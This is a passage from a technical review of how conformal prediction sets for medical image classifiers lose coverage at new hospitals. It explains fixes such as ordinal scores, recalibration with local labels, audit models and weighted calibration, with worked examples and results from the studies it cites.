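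In another configuration, ResNet-50 with APS and a 95% target, the undercoverage on IDRiD was mostly in the severe grade. Overall coverage was 90.7%, but coverage of severe cases was 75.0%, meaning that the prediction sets omitted the correct grade for one severe case in four. Coverage of all other cases works out at about 94%. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would have had little reason to suspect the problem with severe cases.

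These class figures come from few patients. IDRiD has 84 severe cases, and the 95% confidence interval around the 75.0% runs from 64% to 84%. For LAC with EfficientNet-B0, the interval runs from 21% to 40%. Both intervals lie well below their targets, so coverage clearly falls short in both cases, though by how much is uncertain. Other grades have even fewer cases, with 22 mild ones in IDRiD and 35 proliferative ones in Messidor-2. With 35 cases, the measured coverage of a method whose true coverage is 90% could easily fall anywhere from 80% to 100%.

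Severe retinopathy was also the rarest grade in training, with 154 photographs. Hasan and colleagues tried to compensate by weighting mistakes on rare grades more heavily during training, but the classifier was evidently still not good at recognising severe disease in photographs from another clinic.

### A score that keeps the grades together

On IDRiD, with ResNet-50, RAPS and a 95% target, about a fifth of the sets skipped a grade, the kind of gap described earlier. The ordinal score rules such gaps out by building the set outward from the most probable grade:

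1. Start with the grade that has the highest probability.
2. Look at the grades just below and just above the current interval, and add the more probable of the two.
3. Repeat until the interval contains the grade whose score is wanted. The score is the total probability added up to that point.

(As with APS, a randomised version counts only part of the last grade's probability.) The rank argument and its guarantee still apply, because the order in which grades enter the set depends only on the image.

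Suppose the classifier gives grades 0 to 4 the probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30. Moderate disease (grade 2) has the highest probability and proliferative disease (grade 4) the second highest, while severe disease (grade 3) is less probable than either.

| Grade | Probability | APS score | Ordinal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, mild | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
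| 2, moderate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3, severe | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4, proliferative | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If both thresholds were 0.80, APS would return {2, 4} and the ordinal score would return {2, 3}. APS would therefore miss a severe case (grade 3) that looks partly moderate and partly proliferative. The ordinal score would include it because its sets are intervals, so a set that extends from grade 2 toward grade 4 must include grade 3.

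The example also shows that the ordinal score can exclude grade 4. Because grade 4 is at the end of the scale, an interval never includes it just to connect two other grades. An interval that starts lower can reach it only after including grade 3, which uses up some of the allowance. In the example, this raises grade 4's score from 0.75 to 0.90, and it drops out of the set. The effect in IDRiD was negligible. With EfficientNet-B0 and a 90% target, coverage of proliferative cases was 68.8% with the ordinal score and 70.6% with APS, a difference of about one patient in 64.

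Switching from APS to the ordinal score raised coverage of severe cases from 43.1% to 71.0% with EfficientNet-B0, and from 63.6% to 88.3% with ResNet-50. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from this grade. With EfficientNet-B0, the switch captured about 25 more of the 455 true labels, and about 23 of those were severe.

ResNet-50's ordinal sets cover more severe cases than its APS sets mainly because the ordinal score adds labels where this classifier tends to go wrong, not because the sets are larger. At a 90% target, the ordinal sets averaged 2.47 labels and covered 88.3% of severe cases. At a 95% target, the APS sets averaged 2.89 labels and covered only 75.0%.

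That makes the ordinal score a good choice for graded diseases, but it does not correct for the shift. Overall coverage on IDRiD still missed the target with both networks. On Messidor-2 it was 67.6% against a 90% target, about four points better than APS. The best result for severe cases, 94.5% with ResNet-50 at a 95% target, required prediction sets that averaged three of the five grades. The benefit also depends on the vulnerable grade not being at either end of the scale. If a new camera made proliferative disease, the highest grade, the hard one to classify, the ordinal score would offer it no special protection.

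### Which difference caused the loss?

APTOS, IDRiD and Messidor-2 differ in their cameras, patients and graders, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. However, the published counts put an upper limit on how much disease frequency could have contributed.

By the limit given earlier, a change in grade frequencies alone can multiply the miss rate by no more than the largest factor by which any grade's share grew. Between the APTOS training photographs and Messidor-2, that factor was about 1.5, for mild disease (from 10.2% to 15.5%). The vision transformer's APS sets missed 8% of true labels on APTOS, so the change in frequencies could have raised the miss rate to about 12%, for coverage of 88%. Actual coverage was 63.2%, so about 25 of the 29 points lost must have another cause.

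Frequency could have mattered more in IDRiD, where the share of severe cases is 18.5%, compared with 5.3% in APTOS. Take the worst case for EfficientNet-B0 with LAC, in which its sets missed every severe case on APTOS and all its remaining misses fell on proliferative disease, the grade with the next-largest increase. Applying those miss rates to IDRiD's mix of grades gives coverage of 74%. Actual coverage was 65.7%. Frequency may explain a good part of the loss on IDRiD, then, but not all of it. (Both calculations assume that the APTOS calibration and test photographs have the same mix of grades as the training photographs.)

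The remaining loss comes from some combination of different images and different grading, which the available data cannot separate. Hasan and colleagues compared the photographs using a general-purpose network and found partial separation between APTOS and IDRiD. This confirms that the images differ but, as they acknowledge, not that the difference caused the misses. A single panel could regrade a sample from each collection without knowing where the photographs came from, which would show how much of the loss is due to disagreement about grades. This would require a few hundred photographs and no new patients.

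Public collections also differ from what hospitals see. The Messidor-2 test used only photographs that specialists had judged gradable, which makes it too easy, because a clinic also has to deal with blurred and badly lit ones. IDRiD contains far more severe disease than a screening programme would see, which probably makes it too hard. A loss of 24 or 29 points is therefore good evidence that calibration at one clinic can fail badly at another, but it does not reliably predict the loss at any particular hospital.

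### A larger and more varied calibration set

The 366 photographs from a single hospital may be too few and too uniform. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used far more data. It rated how dense the breast tissue looks in a mammogram, on a four-step scale, using 108,230 images from a screening trial with 33 sites. It used a tenth of these, about 10,800, to calibrate with the LAC score, and ran the external test on 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital.

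For several networks, at targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell much further short of the target at the outside hospital than on the trial's own test images, and the prediction sets were larger. The results appear only as graphs, so the loss of coverage is hard to compare with the retinal figures. The calibration set had enough images to make chance error in the threshold negligible, but even with images from 33 sites, it was not representative of the outside hospital.

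The most uncertain categories also changed. In the trial data, the two middle categories had the largest prediction sets, which makes sense because radiologists find them hardest to tell apart. At the outside hospital, the extremely dense category had the largest sets. Many more sets for dense breasts contained all four categories, so they gave the radiologist no information about which category was correct.

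Discarding four-label sets causes problems even without a change of hospital. When Lu and colleagues did this on the trial's own test data at a 95% target, they lost 56% of the predictions, and coverage among the rest was seven points below target.

### Skin lesions and models trained on many images

Another hope is that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of images, will be less sensitive to a change of clinic. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested four that classify an image by matching it with short text descriptions. Three were trained on medical material, and the fourth, OpenAI CLIP, is a general model. They used all four without further training.

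They calibrated APS at a 95% target on 2,050 images from HAM10000, a collection of skin lesions photographed through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. The first outside test used 6,026 images from ISIC 2019 with the same seven diagnoses. The second used 2,106 images from PAD-UFES-20, which consists of ordinary clinical photographs and covers five of the seven diagnoses. This second shift is more severe than a model would face at most new hospitals.

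The last column below, calculated from the set sizes, gives the coverage that sets of the same size would have with randomly chosen labels.

| Model | Test images | Coverage | Worst class | Labels per set | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | ISIC 2019 | 91.2% | 19.5% | 5.23 of 7 | 75% |
| OpenAI CLIP | ISIC 2019 | 100% | 100% | 7.00 of 7 | 100% |
| PubMedCLIP | ISIC 2019 | 85.0% | 9.3% | 6.06 of 7 | 87% |
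| MedSigLIP | ISIC 2019 | 94.7% | 47.3% | 5.52 of 7 | 79% |
| BiomedCLIP | PAD-UFES-20 | 81.0% | 61.9% | 3.58 of 5 | 72% |
| OpenAI CLIP | PAD-UFES-20 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 4.88 of 5 | 98% |
| PubMedCLIP | PAD-UFES-20 | 72.2% | 31.4% | 4.25 of 5 | 85% |
| MedSigLIP | PAD-UFES-20 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 4.89 of 5 | 98% |

Coverage met the 95% target in three of the eight tests and came within half a point in a fourth. In those three, the sets contained nearly every label, so any classifier would have met the target. PubMedCLIP did worse than random picking on both collections. The most useful result is probably MedSigLIP's on ISIC 2019, where the sets reached 94.7% coverage and ruled out about one and a half diagnoses per image, but missed one disease in more than half of its cases.

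Mondrian calibration, with a separate threshold for each diagnosis, helped the neglected classes. Averaged over the four models, coverage of the worst class rose from 44.0% to 80.9% on ISIC 2019 and from 69.8% to 75.1% on PAD-UFES-20. Overall coverage came out at 93.8% and 94.7%, close to the target, with sets of about six labels out of seven and four out of five. The smaller gain on the clinical photographs fits the earlier finding that class-wise thresholds protect less when the images themselves change. (The worst class is the lowest of several noisy figures, some from small classes, so it tends to look worse than it is.)

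Akhtar and Tanveer also designed a method that gives extra protection to classes with poor coverage in validation. It brought every class to at least 95% coverage in all eight tests, but its prediction sets averaged 6.71 of seven possible labels and 4.99 of five. It also referred nearly a third of the clinical photographs to a human without returning a set. They take this to mean that calibration cannot separate diseases that the model itself does not distinguish, which seems right.

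Other studies of medical foundation models report coverage at its target, but they do not calibrate on one dataset and test on another. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, examined nine datasets of retinal, pathology and chest images one at a time, including APTOS and IDRiD, and found valid coverage on all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* pooled the test images from 32 retinal datasets and calibrated on a random fifth of them. Its near-nominal coverage is an average over the pool, which can hide poor coverage on one dataset, just as an average over five grades can hide poor coverage on one grade. Both designs make the calibration and test images exchangeable by construction.

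### When the right answer is not on the list

In a smaller test with lymph-node patches, Akhtar and Tanveer held out one hospital entirely and tested on 10,000 of its patches, half with tumour and half without. BiomedCLIP reached 94.5% coverage, essentially meeting the 95% target. Mehrtens and colleagues, using far more accurate networks, had found that coverage fell at unfamiliar centres in the same kind of data.

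Set size again explains the result. The sets averaged 1.72 labels out of two, so if none were empty, 72% of patches received both labels and were certain to be covered. All the misses then fell on the 28% with a single label, and about one in five of those labels was wrong. A weak classifier can therefore keep its coverage at a new hospital more easily than a strong one.

Every test so far assumed that the patient has one of the diseases on the classifier's list, but patients at a new clinic may have others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, built a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. When they mixed in an equal number of patients with cancers of other organs, coverage was 47.8% against a 95% target. It had to be about half the target because neither label is right for half of the patients,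 so even a prediction set with both labels would miss them. A filter that caught 99% of the slides from other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancers.

The system's coverage reached its targets on a second lung cancer collection of 416 patients. This supports reusing a threshold at a new site only if the first collection was used to calibrate the threshold as well as to train the classifier.

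The ISIC 2019 skin data contained another 2,212 test images of conditions outside the seven diagnoses, which the coverage figures above exclude. If these images were included, even a method that returned all seven labels for every image would cover only 73% of them all. Recalibration cannot fix this, because changing the threshold cannot add the missing conditions to the possible labels.

### Head CT and chest radiographs

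Some studies test a conformal classifier on data from another place without measuring coverage. In *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024) calibrated a detector of bleeding in the brain on 1,546 CT slices from India and tested it on a large multi-institution collection. On that collection they measured sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and a combined accuracy score. They had also picked the cut-off that best separated right from wrong detections on their test data, rather than one that corresponds to a chosen error rate, so there was no nominal coverage to check on the outside data.

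The calibration set included only scans on which three radiologists agreed, but ordinary clinics also receive scans on which they would disagree. A threshold set on the easier cases is likely to be too strict for the full mix at any hospital, even one using the original scanner.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of chest radiograph classification that calibrates at one hospital and measures coverage at another. The closest evidence concerns software that writes radiology reports. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), a prediction set is a selection from ten candidate reports, and it succeeds if it contains an acceptable one. The researchers calibrated with one automatic measure of acceptability and evaluated with another, which is similar to calibrating a classifier on one panel's grades and testing it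 on another panel's.

With a 70% target, one method kept about five of the ten reports and covered 67% to 68%. A second method exceeded the target, but only by keeping 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten. With a 55% target, the first method kept about two reports per set and again fell short, by a point or two. These shortfalls are much smaller than those in the retinal collections, but both measures were built to judge the same reports, and two groups of doctors with different habits could disagree more.

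## Recalibrating with labelled images from the new site

The most direct remedy is to calibrate again at the new hospital. Staff label a sample of their own images, run them through the unchanged classifier, and take a new threshold from the scores of the true labels. The rank argument then works as it did at the first hospital, because the calibration images and the future ones come from the same place. Staff don't need to know whether the scanner, the patients or the graders caused the loss of coverage. If the local graders follow different rules, the new sets cover the grades those graders would assign.

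The new coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across all classes, unless the hospital calibrates each class separately. It also holds only while the distribution of local images stays the same. Recalibrating requires labelled local images and usually produces larger prediction sets.

### Retinal scans from three collections

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to image a cross-section of the retina. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) trained five networks to sort OCT scans into four classes: abnormal new blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, drusen (deposits under the retina) and normal. They used three collections. UCSD has about 84,000 scans from several centres, all taken with Heidelberg Spectralis scanners. OCT-C8 has about 10,900 scans taken with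 various makes of scanner. The third has about 10,900 scans from Noor Eye Hospital in Tehran, which also used the Spectralis.

The prediction sets were Mondrian, with a separate LAC threshold for each class and 95% target coverage. The researchers compared thresholds calibrated on the source collection with thresholds calibrated on 10% of the patients in the target collection, and did not change the networks. The table shows the results for their own "noise-aware" network, which trains on extra copies of each scan with added noise so that it relies less on the texture of one machine's images. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

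| Source and target | Coverage, old thresholds | Coverage, new thresholds | Labels per set, old | Labels per set, new | Single-label sets, old | Single-label sets, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD to OCT-C8 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 1.00 | 1.08 | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| OCT-C8 to UCSD | 96.5% | 95.5% | 1.10 | 1.08 | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| UCSD to Noor | 79.4% | 95.1% | 1.08 | 1.79 | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| OCT-C8 to Noor | 84.6% | 94.9% | 1.37 | 1.84 | 64.8% | 31.0% |

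The transfers between UCSD and OCT-C8 needed little correction. From UCSD to OCT-C8, the old thresholds gave coverage three points below the target. In the other direction, coverage was slightly above the target, so recalibration lowered it by a point and made the prediction sets a little smaller. However, OCT-C8 is compiled from several sources, and the paper doesn't mention checking whether any of its scans also appear in UCSD. Any overlap would make these transfers look easier than a real move to a new site.

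Scans from Noor Eye Hospital were much harder to classify. With the UCSD thresholds, nine scans in ten received a single label, and only 79.4% of sets contained the true label. New thresholds raised this coverage to 95.1% but left only 30.2% of scans with a single label. If no sets were empty, about 61% contained two labels and 9% contained all three possible labels. The network's top choice was right for only 74% of these scans, and new thresholds can't change that. They replace many wrong single labels with larger sets, which is safer but gives a specialist far more scans to read.

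A working clinic would probably see even larger prediction sets. The Noor collection has no label for diabetic swelling, so the researchers removed that class from the network's options, which a clinic with diabetic patients could not do.

UCSD and Noor used the same make of scanner, and OCT-C8 mixes several, so scanner make would have been a poor predictor of which move between datasets was dangerous. Chutani and Yalavarthy point instead to differences in imaging protocol, patients and labelling practice.

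Overall coverage also obscured low coverage of normal scans in one of the easier transfers, from UCSD to OCT-C8. The old thresholds covered 93% to 97% of scans of each disease but only 81.0% of normal scans, and the other four networks had a similar gap. Nearly a fifth of healthy eyes would have received a set without "normal" in it. Recalibration raised coverage of normal scans to 94.2% and increased their average set size only from 0.97 to 1.09 labels.

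### White blood cells

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* tested a classifier trained on one collection of single-cell photographs on 2,000 images from another. The researchers recalibrated on half of these images and measured coverage on the other half. At targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4%. The original thresholds gave 94.1%, 89.8% and 79.7% on all 2,000 images. The results are consistent with the theory, but they can't show that recalibration restores coverage, because coverage was already close to the targets without it.

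The published set sizes are hard to reconcile with the reported error rate of 6%. At the 80% target, 19.6% of the sets were empty and 4.0% contained two or more labels. LAC can return two labels only if its probability cut-off is 0.5 or lower, so no label reached 0.5 on the images with empty sets. According to the paper's own calibration curve, accuracy is below 50% for such images, which implies errors on at least 9.8% of all images. At least one of these figures is probably wrong.

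### How many labels are enough

The coverage a hospital gets depends partly on which calibration images it happens to draw. With n independent calibration cases and no tied scores, the distribution of this coverage has an exact formula.

To see why, replace each calibration score with the share of future true-label scores that are no higher. These n shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, which is the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The kth smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution, so

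coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean is k/(n+1), as in the rank argument. The variance is close to α(1−α)/(n+2), the form in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about four times as many labels. The table applies the formula to a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Position of threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
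|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, checked this on microscope images of nine types of colon tissue. They drew many calibration sets of the same size and measured the coverage from each. With 10 images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The calibration and test images came from the same collection, so the small samples alone caused these failures. Kladny and colleagues object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with a calibration set of any size. The claim is true of the average coverage over many fresh calibrations, but a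 hospital that calibrates once may get coverage well below that average.

A hospital can be more certain of reaching its target coverage if it accepts larger prediction sets. With 50 labels, using the 49th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 46th gives at least a 95% chance that coverage is 90% or more, but average coverage rises to 96%. With 1,000 labels, using roughly the 916th smallest score gives the same assurance, and average coverage is only 91.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes.

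Checking the result also requires labels. Marques (2023) derived the exact distribution of coverage in a finite batch of test cases in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. This coverage varies by chance with both the calibration set and the test sample. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and a 95% target, its standard deviation is about one percentage point, so the 94.6% coverage in the white-blood-cell study is not a sign of failure.

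Class-wise thresholds need at least nine cases per class at a 90% target and 19 at a 95% target. Chutani and Yalavarthy aimed for 95% but set their minimum at five. With only five cases of a class, the exact rule would put that label in every set. If their software instead used the largest of the five scores as the threshold, coverage of that class would average five in six, or 83%. The minimum may have had no effect in their study, because a tenth of the patients in even the smaller collections supplied roughly 1,000 scans, but it is too low for other hospitals to copy.

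### Many scans from one patient

A thousand scans can provide much less information when patients contribute several each than when every scan comes from a different patient. Two scans of the same eye usually show the same disease at the same stage, so if the classifier gets one wrong, it will probably get the other wrong too. The Beta formula assumes independent cases, so it is too optimistic when the calibration set includes repeated scans.

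In an extreme case, a hospital calibrates on 200 scans from five patients, 40 from each, and all scans from the same patient have the same score. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which belongs to the patient with the highest scores. A new patient has a one in six chance of scoring higher, so average coverage is 83% instead of 90%. If the hospital had counted each patient as one case, it would have found that five cases are too few to set a finite threshold for 90% coverage.

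Real scans are less alike than that. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that n scans are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scans per patient and ρ is the correlation between misses on two scans of the same patient. With 1,000 scans from 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 95. The standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target is then about 3 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent cases. Calibrating on one randomly chosen scan per patient avoids the problem, and the guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen scan of a new patient.

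A large calibration set can contain images from very few patients. For its internal test, the white-blood-cell study calibrated on 1,282 images from about six people. Coverage was within one percentage point of every target, which suggests that cells from the same person are not very similar in how hard they are to classify. The theory alone could not have guaranteed that coverage.

Chutani and Yalavarthy correctly kept each patient's scans on one side of the split, but they don't report the number of patients. In the transfer from OCT-C8 to Noor, their simplest network averaged 92.1% coverage after recalibration, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points across three runs. That is far more variation than 1,000 independent scans would produce, regardless of the network's quality. A few patients who supplied many of the scans could explain it, although the transfer from UCSD to Noor shows no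 such spread.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured the effect of a similar mistake. They put questions about medical images to five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and looked for a confidence threshold above which no more than 20% of the answers would be wrong. All five models answered every question, so the answers to one question were correlated. When the researchers counted every answer as an independent case, they could accept 26.9% of the answers using one confidence score, but when they counted each question once, they could accept only 6.0%. On new questions, 20.9% of the answers above the looser threshold were wrong, which exceeded the limit. Each image also had about 12 questions, and when the researchers counted each image once, they could not accept any answers using any of the nine confidence scores adopted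 from work on everyday photographs.

### Cases that the old classifier gets wrong

Even with plenty of independent labels, a new threshold can meet its overall coverage target and still fail on a recognisable minority of cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) shows this on CAMELYON17 lymph-node patches, where Mehrtens and colleagues had found that recalibration restores marginal coverage. Zhou and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on patches from one hospital. In their target distribution, 90% of patches came from that hospital and 10% from another.

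With 2,000 labels from this mixture and a 90% target, ordinary recalibration of APS covered 90.1% of patches. To find where the classifier performed poorly, the researchers compared each test patch with the 50 most similar patches in a separate labelled sample. Where the classifier had correctly labelled a third or fewer of those neighbours, coverage was 24.1%. Judging by the other coverage figures, such patches made up at most about 3% of the total, so they hardly affected the average. Most prediction sets contained one label, and for these patches that label was usually wrong.

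Their remedy adds a second model, called an audit model, which estimates how likely the old classifier is to be right about a given image. The version that aims at overall coverage works as follows:

1. Split the labelled target images into two halves.
2. Run the old classifier on the first half and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
3. Train the audit model to predict that mark from the image's features, the classifier's probabilities and the image's distance from the original training data.
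4. For every other image, replace the classifier's probability for its top label with the audit model's estimate, and give the remainder to the other labels.
5. Calibrate in the usual way on the second half.

Suppose the old classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.97, but the audit model estimates that the classifier is right about such images only 60% of the time. The probabilities become 0.60 for "tumour" and 0.40 for "no tumour", so a prediction set that contained only "tumour" may now contain both labels.

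The table compares this version with ordinary recalibration and with a classifier retrained on half the labels and calibrated on the rest. "Hard patches" are those where the old classifier got at most a third of the neighbours right.

| Method | Target labels | Overall coverage | Labels per set | Coverage of hard patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recalibration | 500 | 90.1% | 1.04 | 19.7% |
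| Audited | 500 | 90.1% | 1.05 | 78.8% |
| Retrained | 500 | 90.1% | 1.25 | 88.8% |
| Ordinary recalibration | 2,000 | 90.1% | 1.04 | 24.1% |
| Audited | 2,000 | 89.9% | 1.03 | 89.7% |
| Retrained | 2,000 | 90.2% | 1.13 | 91.1% |

Under ordinary recalibration, more labels barely improved coverage of the hard patches, because they only made the estimate of a single shared threshold more precise. The audited sets covered most of these patches without being larger overall. With 500 labels, the audit model's coverage of them was still noticeably below the target.

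This version has a proof only for overall coverage. Another version sets thresholds by the audit model's score, and Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound on its coverage of the truly unreliable cases. That bound is below the target coverage by 1 + α times the share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the share that are unreliable. If 3% of cases are unreliable and the audit model puts 1% of all cases in the wrong group, a 90% target guarantees only about 53% coverage of the unreliable cases. The evidence for auditing rare failures therefore comes from the experiments.

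The experiment is closer to a hospital that has begun to receive some outside slides than to a move to a new site. But audited recalibration kept its advantage over ordinary recalibration when the other hospital supplied 40% of the patches. With 500 labels, the audited version covered 90.8% of the hard patches with an average of 1.09 labels per prediction set, while the ordinary version covered 48.9% with an average of 1.28.

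### Sixteen images per class

Some hospitals will have far fewer labels than this. A common approach is to take a medical vision-language model, which has already learned to match images with text, and adapt it with a handful of labelled examples. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, using up to 16 labelled images per class on nine tasks with tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest radiographs.

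Adapting the models raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points. When the researchers then calibrated on the images they had used for adaptation, coverage fell below its target. An adapted model fits the images it learned from better than it fits new ones, so the calibration scores are too low and the threshold is too strict.

Splitting 16 images per class into two groups would leave little for either purpose. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues instead use full conformal prediction, an older form of the method that does not need a split. For each new image, it works through the possible labels:

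1. Assume that the new image has a particular label, and add it to the labelled images.
2. Fit the classifier to this enlarged collection.
3. Score every image in the collection with the fitted classifier.
4. Keep the label if the new image's score is no higher than the threshold from the labelled images' scores.

When the assumed label is the true one, the new image has been used in the fitting in the same way as all the others. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the usual coverage argument applies. The drawback is that each new image requires one fit per possible label, or five for a retinopathy photograph. The researchers made this practical by leaving the large network unchanged and fitting only a final layer, using a formula that adds each class's image features to the features of its text description. They report prediction sets up to 27% more efficient than those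 from ordinary calibration without adaptation, with the same coverage.

The labelled images included equal numbers from each class. In a screening clinic most patients are healthy, so label shift alone could make marginal coverage miss its target. Class-wise thresholds would normally solve this, but 16 images per class are enough for a finite threshold at a 90% target but too few at 95%.

A later paper, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026), makes the idea workable for tasks with many labels. It first discards the least likely labels with an ordinary conformal predictor that may exclude the true label 0.5% of the time, then runs full conformal prediction on the labels that remain. The error rates of the two steps add up to the total the user allows. This took about 30 milliseconds per image on ImageNet's thousand classes, and coverage varied less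 than with split calibration. The paper tests the method on general image collections, not medical ones.

### Would the labels be better spent on retraining?

Recalibration does not improve a weak classifier, so scarce labels might be better used to improve the classifier itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing two uses of the labels. The first used all of them to set a threshold for an existing confidence score. The second used half to retrain the small model that produces the score and half to set its threshold. They measured the share of answers that could be accepted with an error rate of at most 20%, so their results concern accepting or rejecting single answers, not prediction sets.

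Splitting 1,000 labelled questions about scans and radiographs between retraining the score and setting one threshold for all five models raised the share of answers allowed from 6.8% to 37.6%. On pathology questions, no threshold for an existing score qualified at any number of labels tested, while splitting 2,500 labels allowed 11.4% of answers. But for one model whose existing score was already good, using all 500 labels to set the threshold allowed 48.7% of answers, compared with 5.1% after a split. Retraining helps when labels are plentiful or the existing score is poor, but it can do harm when labels are few and the existing score is good.

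The CAMELYON17 comparison supports the same conclusion. With 500 labels, retraining produced much larger sets than auditing, and with 2,000 the difference was smaller. Zhou and colleagues retrained their network with the same recipe as the original, using only half of the new labels. A hospital would more likely continue training from the old network's weights, which should need fewer images, so the comparison probably understates how well retraining would perform.

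At Noor Eye Hospital, a correct threshold still left about 70% of scans without a single-label prediction set, and only a better classifier could reduce that number much. A new hospital usually can't tell in advance whether it will have the same problem, so it makes sense to use the first few hundred labelled images to set a threshold and see how many patients get a useful prediction set. If too few do, the hospital can retrain the classifier on those images, but it will then need labelled images from new patients to set the retrained classifier's threshold.

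## What weighted calibration guarantees

Labelling even a few hundred local images takes specialists' time, and a hospital may want to use a classifier before that is done. Weighted calibration instead reuses the source hospital's labelled images, giving more weight to those that are typical of the target hospital. It needs only unlabelled images from the target, which are readily available. However, the target hospital must make an assumption about what has changed, and unlabelled images can't fully test it.

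### Weighting the old scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out the method for covariate shift, in which only the mix of images changes. The weight of an image x is its density ratio:

w(x) = (density of x at the target) / (density of x at the source)

An image twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one has a weight of 2. With n calibration images x₁, …, xₙ and a new image x, the procedure is:

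1. Find the weights of the calibration images and of the new image.
2. Divide each weight by the total, w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x), so that the n+1 shares add up to 1.
3. Attach each calibration image's share to its nonconformity score. Attach the new image's share to a score of infinity, because nobody knows the score of its true label.
4. Starting from the lowest score, add up the shares until the total reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold.

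With equal weights, every share is 1/(n+1) and the threshold is the same as in unweighted conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the shares, so only the weights' relative sizes matter.

For example, suppose a hospital calibrated on nine images, six from scanner A and three from scanner B. At the new hospital, scanner B takes two thirds of the images instead of one third. If each scanner's images and labels are otherwise alike at the two hospitals, the weights depend only on the scanner. Images from scanner A have a weight of 0.5 because its share halves, and images from scanner B have a weight of 2 because its share doubles. (Tibshirani and colleagues describe the same shortcut for two hospitals that differ only in the share of patients with a known characteristic, such as sex.) The new image comes from scanner B, so it also has a weight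 of 2, and the total weight is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11.

| Score | Scanner | Weight of each image | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.2, 0.2 | A | 0.5 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.3, 0.3 | A | 0.5 | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 0.4 | A | 0.5 | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | B | 2 | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.7 | B | 2 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| 0.9 | B | 2 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| Infinity | B (new image) | 2 | 18.2% | 100% |

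At an 80% target, the ordinary threshold is the eighth of the nine scores, 0.7. The weighted threshold is 0.9, the first score at which the cumulative weight reaches 80%. With LAC, this lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set from 0.30 to 0.10. The sets grow, as they should, because scanner B's images are harder and the new hospital has more of them.

At a 90% coverage target, the ordinary threshold is 0.9. With weighting, the total reaches 90% only at infinity, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. Three images from scanner B are too few to support 90% coverage at a hospital that mostly uses scanner B.

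The threshold also depends on the new image. If the image came from scanner A, its weight would be 0.5 and its share only 5.3%, and the threshold for a 90% target would be 0.9. In general, an image gets every label when its weight is more than α/(1−α) times the total weight of the calibration images, which is one ninth of that total at a 90% target.

Separate thresholds for each scanner would not help here, because three images are too few to give scanner B a finite threshold, even at 80% coverage. With enough images from both scanners, separate thresholds would be the better choice, because their coverage guarantee holds for any mix of the two.

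### Why the weights restore coverage

The ordinary proof relies on the new case's score being equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. Under covariate shift, the ranks are not equally likely, but the weights give the correct probability of each.

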